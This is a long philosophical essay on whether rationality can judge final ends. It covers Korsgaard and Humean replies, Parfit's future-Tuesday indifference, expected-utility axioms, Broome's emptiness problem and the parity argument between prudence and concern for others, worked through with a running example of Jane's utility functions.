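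A genuine requirement must be one that people can fail to meet. If everybody automatically did whatever they believed would serve their ends, telling a friend that she ought to see a dentist would be a prediction that she would go once she understood how a visit would help, rather than advice. There must therefore be people like the man on the windowsill, who have an end and fail to act on it.

An end in this sense also has to be more than a desire. Someone who wants a BMW but doesn't intend to do the kind of work that would pay for one need not be incoherent. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, similarly observed that people are not genuinely required to take the means to ends they merely desire. For Korsgaard, the requirement arises when a person wills an end, that is, commits herself to bringing it about. In doing so, she prescribes both the end and the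 necessary means to herself.

If a person's only reason to pursue an end were that she had chosen it, she could drop it whenever the means became tiresome, and it is hard to see what would be wrong with that. Korsgaard held that a person who wills an end must regard it as good in some sense and think that there is a reason to pursue it. If no end were good in any sense or gave her a reason to pursue it, she would always be mistaken about this, and nothing would justify her obligation to take the means.

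A shorter argument leads to a similar conclusion. Suppose the only principle of practical reason were that a reason for an end is also a reason for the means to it. Then, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, nobody would have a reason to do anything unless there were a reason for some end.

The encyclopedia lists Robert Nozick among the philosophers who thought that instrumental rationality is not enough. In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), he treated it as the part that all theories of rationality share, and proposed further conditions on preferences. For instance, a rational person's preferences should fit her preferences about what to prefer, and she should normally want to preserve her ability to make choices. These conditions go a little beyond Hume, but a reflective egoist who is glad to be one could satisfy them as easily as a reflective utilitarian.

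Korsgaard's weakest assumption is that having an end requires endorsing it. A man may look through his former partner's photographs on his phone every night while seeing nothing good in it and no reason to do it. If he lets the phone run out of power, he has still failed to take the means to his end. So people can be instrumentally irrational about ends that they do not endorse. Korsgaard also argued that someone who was always stopped by timidity, idleness or depression would never really will anything, and so would not exist as an agent. That may be a good reason to avoid constant failure. But a person can miss one dental appointment and remain an agent, so the argument does not explain why a single failure is irrational.

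Even if the argument succeeds, it does not establish which of her functions Jane should adopt. It would show that some ends have authority, and that if Jane wills the end in U_J she must think her own pleasure worth pursuing. She could think this and still deny that the cow's pleasure is worth pursuing. Kant, whose account Korsgaard develops, held that reason also requires people to obey the moral law. That would limit Jane much more, but it would limit U_A as well as U_J, since Kant's law does not require people to maximise pleasure regardless of who feels it.

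### How Humeans reply

James Dreier has defended a Humean view while accepting that the instrumental principle is more than another desire. He adapted a puzzle by Lewis Carroll about a tortoise who accepts the premises of a valid argument but will not accept its conclusion. If we add a premise saying that the conclusion is true if the original premises are, the tortoise accepts that too, but still will not accept the conclusion.

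A woman might have an end and believe that a certain step is necessary for it, but never connect the two. Giving her the additional end of being instrumentally rational would be useless, because she would not take the means to that end either. Dreier inferred that people cannot respond to reasons at all unless they accept instrumental rationality. This gives it a special status that prudence and morality lack. He concluded that all ultimate reasons are instrumental.

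If Dreier is right that one requirement has a special status, a Humean can accept that it does not depend on desire without accepting any others like it. But his conclusion about all reasons does not follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that a disposition may be necessary for having practical reasons without determining anything about what those reasons are. For example, someone who could not draw inferences would be a hopeless detective, but a fingerprint on the window could still be a reason to believe that the butler did it.

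Other Humeans would deny that there is anything for Korsgaard to explain. In *Against All Reason?*, Stephen Finlay responds to the argument that the instrumental norm is a requirement independent of desire, and that there could therefore be other such requirements. He thinks that we must be able to reasonably expect people to follow any such norm and that people must also be able to violate it, and he argues that no interpretation of the instrumental norm meets both conditions. He has also defended the claim that instrumental incoherence is conceptually impossible, so that someone who does not intend the means does not really intend the end. If so, the man on the windowsill does not intend to live. That may be true of some people who behave like this, but it is hard to believe of everyone whom grief or panic stops from doing what they know they must.

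Korsgaard's argument therefore works best against someone who holds that taking the means to one's ends is a genuine requirement but that there are no reasons of any kind for the ends themselves. Desire-based theorists need not hold this, because they think desires provide those reasons. They would tell Jane that her own pleasure is worth pursuing because she wants it, and if she held U_A, they would say the same about everyone's pleasure.

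### The man who does not mind future Tuesdays

Derek Parfit tried to describe an end so arbitrary that nobody could think it rational. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* quotes his example of a man who cares equally about the quality of his experiences in every part of his future except Tuesdays. On a Tuesday, he minds his pain as anyone would. But he never cares about pain or pleasure on future Tuesdays, and he would always choose great suffering on one of them over the mildest pain on another day. He has no theory about Tuesdays that explains this indifference, which is a bare fact about him.

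It is easy to write a utility function for someone like this. Let h(d) be his pleasure minus his pain on day d:

U_T = the sum of h(d) over every day that is not a Tuesday

Suppose an agent gives no weight to pain on Tuesdays. If he can have an operation that causes 100 units of pain on Tuesday or one that causes 1 unit on Wednesday, he assigns the first a utility of 0 and the second a utility of −1, so he chooses the first. He knows exactly how much it will hurt, and his arithmetic is correct.

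The example is more awkward for Humeans than the scratched finger. When someone prefers the destruction of the world, a Humean can say that we mistake our horror at her wickedness for a judgment about her reason. Parfit's man harms nobody but himself and gets almost nothing in return, so it is hard to explain our reaction as moral disapproval. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* uses him against the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. It argues that a fully rational man would see that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad pain is, and would begin to care about pain on future Tuesdays.

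Sharon Street replied in the paper *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*. According to *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post that criticises her, she distinguished two ways of imagining the man. He might be indifferent only in advance, as Parfit described him, so that his preferences change at midnight and he bitterly regrets the booking. His earlier self then tries to make sure that the operation takes place, while his later self tries to escape it. If the clinic charged $10 to change an appointment, he might pay to move the operation from Wednesday to Tuesday and then, just after midnight, pay again to move it back. One could call that irrational because he defeats himself, without claiming that anything is wrong with what he wants at any one moment.

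Alternatively, his indifference might last through Tuesday itself. Street imagined a man, Indy, who feels detached from pain every Tuesday, perhaps because of some strange evolutionary history. He distances himself from it as a Buddhist monk might from the pain of hot coals, so he does not suffer in the ordinary way. Once we picture him in detail, his decision to have the operation on a Tuesday no longer seems so mad.

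The blog post objects that Indy is not really indifferent to Tuesdays. If someone locked him in a dungeon without a calendar, he might notice one morning that he no longer cared about pain and infer that it was Tuesday. His preference reflects a change in how pain affects him, and anyone might prefer to be in pain on days when it will not make them suffer.

A better test, according to the post, uses a man whose psychology is the same all week and whose preference refers to Tuesday as such. He can choose intense suffering on a Tuesday or moderate suffering on a Wednesday, both produced by a machine. Its operators will prevent him from detaching himself on the Tuesday, if necessary by convincing him that it is Wednesday. Someone truly indifferent to Tuesdays would choose the intense suffering, so if Indy chooses the moderate suffering, he was never indifferent to them. If he chooses the intense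 suffering, he no longer looks reasonable.

The objection shows that the Indy example makes the case easier by changing it, but not that the man in the purified case is incoherent, because he follows U_T perfectly. A Humean can still say that he baffles us because no human being is like that, and that a baffling person need not be irrational. Still, the critics seem to have the better argument. The man already treats his pain as worth avoiding on six days of the week and can point to nothing about Tuesday that would make it matter less. But this argument depends on his concern about the other six days, so it would not apply to a man who never minded pain, who would be even stranger but would not be drawing an arbitrary line.

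U_J does not share the Tuesday man's fault, since it counts Jane's pleasure equally on every day of the week. But it does treat Jane differently from everybody else, and in Bob's case that seems rather like treating Tuesday differently from other days. If Bob has no connection with Jane and still devotes his life to her pleasure, he may be unable to explain why she matters and the cow does not. Jane can at least say that she will feel her own pleasure and will not feel the cow's, while nobody can give a comparable reason for singling out Tuesday. Henry Sidgwick, Thomas Nagel and Parfit himself all asked whether a reason like Jane's is good enough when they compared concern for one's own future with concern for others.

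### Desires that survive the facts

Richard Brandt proposed a test that seems to allow some rational criticism of ends without assuming that any of them are good. A desire is rational if it would survive, or even arise from, full awareness of the relevant facts, and irrational otherwise. Full awareness requires bringing the facts vividly to mind more than once, so having read them somewhere is not enough. A boy may long to be a surgeon because he imagines the gratitude of patients. If a month of watching operations would end the longing, it is irrational by this test.

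Brandt's test can have different results for different people. Jane might lose all interest in hamburgers after a clear look at a slaughterhouse, and perhaps stop wanting to live by U_J. A slaughterman who knows what happens to cows may still enjoy his hamburger, so his desire would count as rational under the test. Losing a desire is also not always a sign that it was a bad one, since a vivid enough account of digestion might put Jane off her vegetables too.

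Philosophers have objected that tests like this rely on unstated values. In *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, Adrian Piper accepts that choice with full information is a comparatively neutral idea of rationality, but she objects to Brandt's next step. Brandt wanted to show that rational people would choose a society with a utilitarian moral code, so he restricted the argument to people whose rational desires are benevolent. Piper thinks this made the conclusion inevitable. In her view, any argument of this kind must give up some objectivity to justify a morality. In Jane's case, U_J may pass a neutral test for one person and U_A for another, while a test adjusted so that U_A always passes will not persuade anyone who did not already care about cows.

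The test itself may not be entirely neutral, because somebody has to decide what counts as seeing the facts clearly. The same problem arises for a related proposal in Christoph Fehige's *Instrumentalism* (2001). Fehige suggested that a state of affairs is dear to a person if she would be pleased on fully representing it to herself. He saw that this needs qualifying, since she might be pleased because of a drug that makes her enthusiastic about everything, or feel nothing at the thought of her cosy flat because she has lived there for years. He proposed asking how she would feel in a cool hour, when she is sober and undistracted, and thought the details could be adjusted to suit the role the idea has to play. But why should a cool hour count for more than a passionate one? Hume would have recognised the preference for calm but denied that it comes from reason.

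### Making a vague end specific

People often begin with ends that are too vague to act on. Aurel Kolnai, David Wiggins and Henry Richardson all argued that much deliberation consists of working out what such an end amounts to. Someone who wants an interesting holiday, for example, has to decide what would count as interesting before she can look for the means to it. Kolnai went furthest, and Sylvan's *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* cites him for the view that all genuinely practical reasoning is about ends.

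Sylvan takes an example from Richardson in which a diner wants something light and vegetarian. Only one salad on the menu qualifies. The diner thinks it would be very nice and orders it. His general aim has become the specific aim of eating that salad, which he wants for its own sake and not as a means to eating something light and vegetarian. In another of Sylvan's examples, someone who intends to respect a housemate's privacy decides to knock before entering her room. Knocking is what respecting her privacy consists in on this occasion, not a cause of that respect.

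If this is right, reasoning can change a person's final ends without discovering any new means, which the purely instrumental view seems to rule out. Defenders of that view could answer that the diner settled on the salad because he liked the thought of it, so his other desires explain the choice. That answer is less plausible for privacy than for the salad, because a person can be wrong about what respecting privacy involves. Someone who thought she respected her housemate's privacy by reading only the short letters would have misunderstood her own aim, whatever she liked.

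Jane could deliberate in this way if she began with the wish to live well. She might decide that living well means enjoying herself (U_J) or adding to the pleasure in the world (U_A), so the two utility functions would be rival ways of specifying the same wish. The right choice would depend on what a good life is, which Jane couldn't settle by consulting her desires or by calculation. If she chose U_A, she would still have to decide how to weigh her pleasure against the cow's.

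An ideal agent, as decision theorists usually describe her, has no vague ends left to make specific, because her utility function already assigns a number to every outcome. Kolnai, Wiggins and Richardson were describing how a person might come to have something like a utility function. A theorist who starts with the finished function leaves that reasoning out, and so cannot tell whether the agent did it well.

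## Does expected-utility theory already restrict ends?

A person has a utility function in the modern sense only if her preferences meet certain conditions, called axioms. Supporters of the purely instrumental view usually regard the axioms as consistency requirements that leave her free to want anything. Jean Hampton argued that the axioms do limit what a person may care about when she gambles. John Broome argued that they rule out nothing unless rationality also restricts some preferences directly. If either is right, someone who accepts expected utility theory has already gone beyond the purely instrumental view. Whether this counts against "maximise Jane's pleasure" (U_J) or "maximise pleasure" (U_A) is a separate question.

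### The four axioms

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms apply to lotteries. In the table, pA + (1 − p)C is a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. A ≽ B means that the agent likes A at least as much as B, A ≻ B means that she prefers A to B, and A ~ B means that she is indifferent between them.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | She can compare any two options | A ≽ B or B ≽ A |
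| Transitivity | Her preferences do not run in a circle | If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C |
| Continuity | Some mixture of a better and a worse option is exactly as good, for her, as an option in between | If A ≽ B ≽ C, then pA + (1 − p)C ~ B for some p from 0 to 1 |
| Independence | Mixing the same thing into two options, in the same proportion, does not change their order | A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C, for any C and any p above 0 |

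Von Neumann and Morgenstern also assumed that only the overall chances matter, so a lottery whose prizes are other lotteries is equivalent to a single draw with the same overall odds.

Completeness is hard to defend as a rule about means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone choosing between a career as a dancer and one as a doctor in a remote region. She may be unable to rank the two and yet not think them equally good, and she can still take sensible steps towards whichever she chooses. Many philosophers deny that rationality requires her to rank them. Most decision theorists, following Richard Jeffrey, require only that she be able to fill the gaps in her preferences without breaking the other axioms. U_A has such a gap until somebody fixes the exchange rate between Jane's pleasure and the cow's, and any rate would satisfy completeness.

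Transitivity is the axiom most plausibly seen as a rule about means. Suppose a driver prefers car B to car A because it is faster, C to B because it is safer, and A to C because it is better looking. If she starts with A, she will swap it for B, swap B for C, and then pay $10 to swap C for A. She now has the car she started with and $10 less, which is worse by her own standards. This "money pump" argument does not depend on which car she ought to want. Some philosophers, including Larry Temkin, reply that different features can properly matter in different comparisons. Broome thinks transitivity is part of what "better" means.

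Most people who reject continuity because they say they would never risk their lives for $10 would still cross a road to pick up a $10 note they had dropped. An agent who gives one end absolute priority is a harder case. Suppose Jane wants above all to spare the cow, and considers her own pleasure only to break ties. A and B both leave the cow unharmed, but A gives Jane 10 units of pleasure and B gives her none. C harms the cow by 1 unit and gives Jane nothing. She prefers A to B and B to C. She likes any lottery between A and C less than B if it has some chance of C, because it puts the cow at risk, and more than B if it has no chance of C, because it is then just A. No probability of getting A makes her indifferent between the lottery and B. She therefore violates continuity because of how she ranks her ends, even though she may be excellent at finding ways to spare cows.

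Many people violate independence in a pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais. A lottery has 100 tickets. In the first choice, one can have $2,400 for certain, or a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last. In the second, one can have $2,400 on 34 tickets or $2,500 on 33, and nothing otherwise. Many people take the certain $2,400 in the first choice and the chance of $2,500 in the second. If we set the utility of $0 at 0, their preferences imply:

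First choice: u($2,400) > 0.33 · u($2,500) + 0.66 · u($2,400), so 0.34 · u($2,400) > 0.33 · u($2,500)

Second choice: 0.33 · u($2,500) > 0.34 · u($2,400)

No utility function over sums of money can satisfy both lines. People who choose this way often say that losing a certain $2,400 would be worse than losing a gamble they would probably have lost anyway. They do not seem to have misjudged the means to their ends.

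### Why both of Jane's functions satisfy the axioms

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem also holds in reverse. Anyone who ranks lotteries by the expected value of some function satisfies the axioms, as long as the function gives every outcome a finite number.

This is easy to check because expected utilities are ordinary numbers. Any two numbers can be compared, and "at least as great as" is transitive. If B falls between A and C, the p that continuity requires is

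p = (EU(B) − EU(C)) / (EU(A) − EU(C))

Independence holds because mixing C into two options multiplies both of their expected utilities by p and adds the same amount to each.

Jane's hamburger, vegetables and evening that ends in a hangover score 3, 1 and −3 on U_J. The vegetables come in the middle, and Jane is indifferent between them and a lottery with a 2/3 chance of the hamburger and a 1/3 chance of the hangover. On U_A, the same outcomes score −47, 1 and −3. The hangover now comes in the middle, and she is indifferent between it and a lottery with an 11/12 chance of the vegetables and a 1/12 chance of the hamburger. Her preferences are very different in the two cases, but both sets satisfy continuity.

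The same proof applies to the function about postage stamps and to U_T, the function of Parfit's man who does not mind pain on future Tuesdays. The axioms therefore give no basis for choosing between U_J and U_A. If infinitely many beings felt pleasure, the total in U_A might be infinite or undefined. That would be a reason to change how U_A adds up pleasure, but not a reason to ignore the pleasure of cows.

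### Caring about the gamble itself

Von Neumann and Morgenstern offered their theory to economists as a way of predicting behaviour. Hampton (1994), in *The Failure of Expected-Utility Theory as a Theory of Reason*, examined its later use as an account of reason. It can be defended in that role as a theory of how to satisfy a preference when one has many others, which Hampton calls a "global" instrumental theory in her chapter *Expected Utility Theory and Consequentialism* (2009). She objects that people may have preferences about features of the gambles themselves, which the axioms do not allow for. A purely instrumental theory would have to accept these preferences like any others and specify how to satisfy them.

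Suppose Jane has one slice of cake left and must give it to Bob or Carol. She thinks it would be equally good for either to have it, but she would rather toss a coin than simply hand it to one of them, because a toss is fair. If A is Bob's getting the cake and B is Carol's getting it, then A ~ B. By independence, mixing each of these with an even chance of B should leave her indifferent:

½A + ½B ~ ½B + ½B

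The right-hand side is B, so independence requires her to be indifferent between tossing the coin and giving Carol the cake. She isn't, so she violates independence, even though tossing a coin is a perfectly good means to being fair. Someone who enjoys suspense has a similar problem if she prefers a lottery with two draws to one with a single draw and the same odds, because von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed that the number of draws makes no difference.

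The usual reply is that these examples describe the outcomes incompletely. Carol's getting the cake after a fair toss is a different outcome from Carol's getting it because Jane picked her, and once we list these separately, Jane no longer violates independence. We can treat Allais's gamblers the same way by adding regret to the outcome in which someone turns down a certain $2,400 and wins nothing. Lara Buchak thinks this misdescribes some of these gamblers. In her view, winning nothing may be equally bad in both choices, but it counts more against a gamble when the alternative is safe. Her theory therefore adds a function that measures how willing a person is to risk something bad for a chance of something good.

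Hampton's objection is persuasive if outcomes consist only of sums of money or slices of cake. It is much weaker if they can include fairness, suspense and regret, because the theory can then accommodate nearly anything a gambler might care about, though it may also accommodate too much.

### Maurice and the mountains

Some redescriptions are obviously reasonable. In an example from Amartya Sen, a guest chooses between two desserts, and the host gets the other. The guest takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but politely takes the small apple when the alternative is the big one. These preferences seem circular only if we describe each outcome by what the guest eats. Taking the big apple and leaving the host the small one is a different outcome from taking the big apple and leaving her an orange.

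Broome's *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) distinguishes two kinds of Humean. Extreme Humeans hold only that no individual preference is irrational. Moderate Humeans add that some preferences are irrational in combination, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Someone who holds the purely instrumental view and accepts the axioms is a moderate Humean, and Broome argues that this position is unstable.

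His example is Maurice, whose case Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, reconstructs in detail. Maurice would rather go to Rome than go mountaineering, and would rather stay at home than go to Rome. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home. If H is home, R is Rome and M is mountaineering, his preferences form a circle:

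H ≻ R ≻ M ≻ H

Maurice replies that there are two ways of staying at home. He is happy to stay there when the alternative is Rome, but he would feel like a coward if he stayed there after refusing the mountains. If we call these outcomes H_r and H_m, the circle disappears:

H_r ≻ R ≻ M ≻ H_m

Anyone can avoid violating transitivity by describing each outcome partly by what they turned down. Suppose a woman chooses between A and B, then between B and C, and then between C and A. Under these descriptions, her first choice is between A-instead-of-B and B-instead-of-A, her second is between B-instead-of-C and C-instead-of-B, and so on. No outcome appears in more than one choice. Transitivity applies only when two preferences share an outcome, so she cannot violate it whatever she chooses. Broome called this difficulty the emptiness problem.

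A Humean can reject some redescriptions without judging anyone's ends. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people considered policies against a disease that was expected to kill 600. Most preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. But when the same policies were described by the number of deaths, most preferred a one-in-three chance that nobody would die to the certainty that 400 would. A respondent who insisted that saving 200 of the 600 was a different outcome from letting 400 die would be making a factual mistake. Maurice makes no such mistake about his two ways of staying at home, which really are different because only one of them follows a refusal to climb.

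Broome suggested two ways to limit redescription. One is to count outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If worrying about cowardice is not a good enough reason, H_r and H_m are the same outcome, and Maurice's preferences are circular after all. The other is to let Maurice distinguish the outcomes but require him to be indifferent between them unless something makes a preference rational. That would require H_r ~ H_m, but his other preferences imply H_r ≻ H_m by transitivity, so he would still be inconsistent.

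Under either proposal, somebody has to decide whether cowardice is a good enough reason for Maurice to prefer one evening at home to another. That is a judgment about what he may want, and a moderate Humean thinks rationality provides no basis for it. Broome concluded that a moderate Humean must either become an extreme Humean or stop being a Humean.

Adrian Piper raises a related problem in *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* with the example of Sylvester, who decides that he would be happier as a rich dentist than as a poet. He then spends his time writing poems and publishing a little magazine, neglecting his practice and regretting the money he loses. We could describe him as consistent by saying that poetry must now matter more to him than happiness. But if we always adjust the priorities we attribute to a person to fit what he does, nothing he does can conflict with them.

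### How Humeans can answer

James Dreier thought Broome's limits were too strict and that decision theory could serve as a minimal theory of practical reason without them. Maurice may care about whatever he likes, including how one option compares with another, as long as his preferences fit together. As Mamou reports, Dreier proposed asking Maurice whether he prefers the mountains to home because he cares about what staying at home would mean when he could have gone climbing. If he does, he should prefer H_r to M. He can never face that choice, since staying at home when the mountains are on offer would be H_m, but he can imagine it. If instead he has not noticed that his preferences are circular, or has noticed and does not care, he is irrational. Transitivity can therefore still be violated, without anyone having to judge whether cowardice is worth worrying about.

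Mamou objects that this test excludes people who seem reasonable. Mauricette makes the same choices as Maurice for different reasons. She loves skiing, so she prefers the mountains to home, and she loves Rome even more. But she gets homesick if she goes to Rome when she could have stayed at home, so she prefers home to Rome. She has no reason to prefer H_r to M, so she fails the test.

Dreier could answer by asking Mauricette about Rome, since that is the outcome she divides in two. She should prefer going to Rome instead of the mountains over staying at home, and she presumably does. Mamou anticipates a broader test like this and complains that a person would have to work through many imaginary comparisons before she could claim to be rational. That would be a burden for an ordinary person but not for an ideal agent, who already has preferences between all these outcomes if she satisfies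 completeness.

Mamou also gives his own reply to Broome. Decision theory starts from a description of the options that is supposed to include everything relevant that the agent cares about. Maurice's preferences are irrational if his original three outcomes meet this standard, and rational if the description with two ways of staying at home does. Maurice cannot claim that both descriptions are right. Choosing between them is a task for a separate theory of representation. A moderate Humean's thesis concerns only preferences over outcomes already described, so a moderate Humean can accept limits on redescription.

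This mostly moves the problem to an earlier stage, where Mamou accepts that an argument against Humeans might succeed. An agent cannot easily use expected utility theory to choose the description either, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it is unclear what utility function she could use to compare two descriptions of her own decision. Jane had much the same difficulty choosing between U_J and U_A without already holding one of them.

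A simpler answer is to describe the outcomes in as much detail as the agent cares about. We can then answer whether Maurice minds refusing a climb without approving or disapproving of his concern. This works only if his concerns are more than his choices. Hoffmann (2009), in *The Role of the Instrumental Principle in Economic Explanations*, describes a kind of utility theory in economics that treats preferences as nothing more than hypothetical choices. Economists who accept it cannot tell a Maurice who dreads looking like a coward from one who is merely muddled, so they have no good answer to the emptiness problem.

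Other Humeans can tell the two apart, and the difference may show if someone tries to use Maurice as a money pump. Suppose he has a ticket to Rome, and a travel agent offers to exchange it for a quiet week at home, planning to then sell him a place on a climb. If Maurice knows this and really hates refusing climbs, he will see that accepting means either paying to climb or staying home feeling like a coward. He prefers Rome to both, so he will keep his ticket. A muddled Maurice who considers each offer separately may keep trading from one option to the next until he runs out of money.

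Broome is still right that any pattern of choices among real options could be rational for somebody with suitable concerns. Moderate Humeans can accept this. They already grant that we cannot tell whether someone who pours petrol into her tonic is irrational until we know what she believes, and needing to know what she cares about as well is not much worse.

Even if Broome's argument succeeded, it would not favour either of Jane's functions. It would show that rationality must require indifference between some outcomes, but not which ones. The man with U_T would be irrational under a rule that equal pains matter equally whatever day they fall on, and a Jane who holds U_J would be irrational under a rule that they matter equally whoever feels them. Nothing about Maurice's holiday supports the second rule, and an egoist could accept the first rule without accepting the second.

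## If Jane must weigh tomorrow's hangover, must she weigh the cow's pain?

An egoist may give equal weight to her own equal pains whatever day they fall on, but not give the same weight to equal pains felt by others. Several philosophers have doubted that she can justify this difference. If Jane would be irrational to ignore tomorrow's hangover just because she does not feel it tonight, she may be equally irrational to ignore the cow's pain, which she does not feel either. This parity argument threatens "maximise Jane's pleasure" (U_J) more seriously than the axioms of expected utility theory do. But someone who accepts the parity need not adopt "maximise pleasure" (U_A), because she can conclude instead that ignoring the hangover is not irrational.

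### The argument in steps

In its simplest form, the argument has three premises:

1. Jane would be irrational to give tomorrow's pain no weight merely because she does not feel it now.
2. Jane does not feel the cow's pain now either.
3. No other difference between the two pains makes it rational to ignore the cow's but not her own.

Therefore, Jane would be irrational to give the cow's pain no weight.

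Premise 3 most needs defending, because Jane will feel the hangover but will never feel the cow's pain. A supporter of the argument has to explain why "I will feel it" is no better a reason for concern than "somebody will feel it".

The conclusion requires only that Jane give the cow's pain some weight, but this could easily change what she should order. With the figures used earlier, she should order the vegetables if she gives the cow's pain more than one twenty-fifth of the weight she gives her own.

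Premise 1 seems secure when we picture someone who violates it. Derek Parfit's character Proximus cares more about the near future, so he prefers intense pain later to mild pain now. *Temporal Neutrality* (2007), a blog post, defends the natural verdict that he is irrational, on the grounds that timing alone cannot matter. But Parfit pointed out that people are also relieved when something painful is over. Jane would probably rather learn that she had a dreadful hangover last week than that she will have a mild one tomorrow. If timing never matters, that preference is irrational too. The parity argument can avoid this problem because it needs only a claim about pains that Jane can still prevent.

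### Robbing one's own pension

davidpearce relied on the same comparison when he brought up the thief who steals from her own pension fund. Most people would call her foolish. If she stole the money from another old woman, they would call her wicked, and few would add that she was irrational. davidpearce thought that rationality was at stake in both cases, because both thieves let a weaker interest override a stronger one that they cannot feel at the moment.

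He also imagined two slaveholders, Jane and Jill. Both want a comfortable life, and neither believes in objective moral facts. Both know that their slaves' wish to be free is stronger than their own wish for comfort, though they cannot experience that wish themselves. Jill acts on the stronger preference and frees her slaves. Jane admits that it is stronger but keeps her slaves, reasoning that they have no means of getting what they want. For davidpearce, Jill is the ideal rational agent.

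Jill lacks a belief in moral facts, but davidpearce argued that she doesn't need one to consider her slaves. He compared them with "Pensioner Jill", the old woman Jill will become. Jill cannot feel Pensioner Jill's wish not to be destitute, yet she considers it when she is tempted to raid her savings, and she needs no belief in moral facts to do so.

Another participant, khafra, asked whether comparing utilities across people already requires moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts. Such comparisons do require a common scale, but Jill also needs one to compare her wishes at thirty with her wishes at eighty. The need for a common scale therefore does not clearly distinguish comparisons between people from comparisons within one person's life.

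Slavery is a less useful example than the pension because Jane's conduct is so vile that it is hard to judge her reasoning separately. She contradicts herself only if she accepts that one should act on the strongest preference, whoever has it. davidpearce thought that anyone who takes her own old age seriously has to accept this. But a prudent woman might care about her future preferences because they will be hers, and only then compare their strength.

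### Sidgwick's question and Nagel's answer

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick made this comparison in *Methods of Ethics* (1907). Egoists ask utilitarians why anyone should give up her own happiness for the greater happiness of somebody else. Sidgwick thought egoists should then face a similar question: "Why should I sacrifice a present pleasure for a greater one in the future?" He found it especially awkward for followers of Hume, who held that the self is only a series of connected experiences. If that is right, it is unclear why it should matter so much that tomorrow's headache belongs to the same series as tonight's drink.

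Sidgwick accepted that prudence is rational. Brink (2010), in *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality*, quotes his principle that "Hereafter as such is to be regarded neither less nor more than Now". The words "as such" allow for other differences. Sidgwick thought that people could reasonably discount a future pleasure because it was uncertain, or give more weight to a period when they would be better able to enjoy themselves. Jane may therefore discount the hangover if she has a good chance of sleeping it off. By the same reasoning, she may discount the cow's pain if she doubts that her order makes any difference to it, but not merely because it is the cow's. Sidgwick noted that Bentham, Mill and utilitarians generally took account of every being capable of pleasure and pain.

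Sidgwick accepted both prudence and a principle of benevolence as self-evident, but could not show that benevolence must override prudence when they conflict. In the chapter *Hedonism*, G. E. Moore quotes Sidgwick's admission that a man may find benevolence self-evident and still think it irrational to sacrifice his own happiness to any other end. Sidgwick concluded that morality could be completely rational only if someone proved the two principles were in harmony.

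Thomas Nagel, in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), tried to extend prudence to other people. He argued that when Jane judges that she has a reason to stop drinking now, she is committed to a tenseless judgment, which she could accept on any date: there is a reason for Jane to stop at eleven o'clock on Friday. Someone who could make only the present-tense judgment would fail to see the present as one time among others, which Nagel called "dissociation". He thought that egoists are similarly dissociated from other people, because they fail to see themselves as one person among others.

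An egoist may reply that she knows she is one person among others. She thinks Bob has as much reason to pursue his pleasure as she has to pursue hers. Nagel needs her to agree that Bob's pleasure also gives her a reason. *Incompletely Relative Rationality* (2005), another blog post, explains why she might be under pressure to agree. Suppose we defend prudence by saying that whatever will be a reason for Jane tomorrow must already be a reason for her tonight. Someone can then fairly ask why a reason for Bob is not also a reason for Jane.

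### Parfit's three theories

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit used this argument against egoism from two directions, comparing three theories. On the self-interest theory, as The New York Review of Books summarizes it, a rational person acts so that her life as a whole goes as well as possible. On the present-aim theory, she does whatever will best achieve her current aims, regardless of her later goals. On the third theory, an impartial morality, it does not matter who receives a benefit or when.

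Jane's case has a utility function to match each theory. U_A matches the impartial morality and U_J the self-interest theory. Leaving out her later pleasure as well gives a third function, U_N, or "maximise Jane's pleasure now", where "now" means tonight:

U_A = Jane tonight + Jane later + everyone else

U_J = Jane tonight + Jane later

U_N = Jane tonight

On U_N, the drink scores 4 and abstaining scores 0, while the hamburger scores 3 and the vegetables score 1.

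| Function | Between times | Between persons | This evening | Dinner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U_N | Partial | Partial | Drink | Hamburger |
| U_J | Neutral | Partial | Abstain | Hamburger |
| U_A | Neutral | Neutral | Abstain | Vegetables |

U_J agrees with U_A about the drink and with U_N about dinner, so its defenders face objections from both. If an egoist says that the cow's pain gives her no reason to act because she does not feel it, someone who holds U_N can say that tomorrow's headache gives her no reason to act because she does not feel it now. If the egoist answers that pain is bad whenever it happens, someone who holds U_A can add that it is bad whoever feels it. Parfit argued that if a reason can have force only for the agent, it can have force for her only at the time of acting. He concluded that a theory of reasons should be relative to both persons and times or to neither,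 and he regarded the self-interest theory as "incompletely relative".

U_N is only one example of what a present-aim theorist might recommend. If Jane's strongest aim tonight is to feel well tomorrow, present-aim theory also implies that she should go home. Present-aim theorists who follow Hume deny only that she is required to have that aim.

Korsgaard found a similar parallel between egoism and John Stuart Mill's argument for utilitarianism. Mill reasoned that because each person's happiness is a good to that person, the general happiness is a good to everyone taken together. Yet the greatest total may require sacrificing somebody's happiness, and that person can fairly ask what he gets out of it. Korsgaard thought the same difficulty arises when a desire has to go unsatisfied for the sake of a person's overall happiness. Sidgwick had already objected to Mill that many people's desires,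 each for a different part of the general happiness, do not add up to anybody's desire for the whole.

### Aims that refer back to their holder

The egoist's aim is the agent-relative "maximise my pleasure", rather than U_J, which Bob could also hold. "Maximise my pleasure now" is relative to time as well, so it gives Jane a different utility function every day. Tonight's function favours drinking, while tomorrow's will favour her having gone home. Jane tonight and Jane tomorrow therefore have conflicting aims, as Jane and Bob did when they both wanted the last hamburger.

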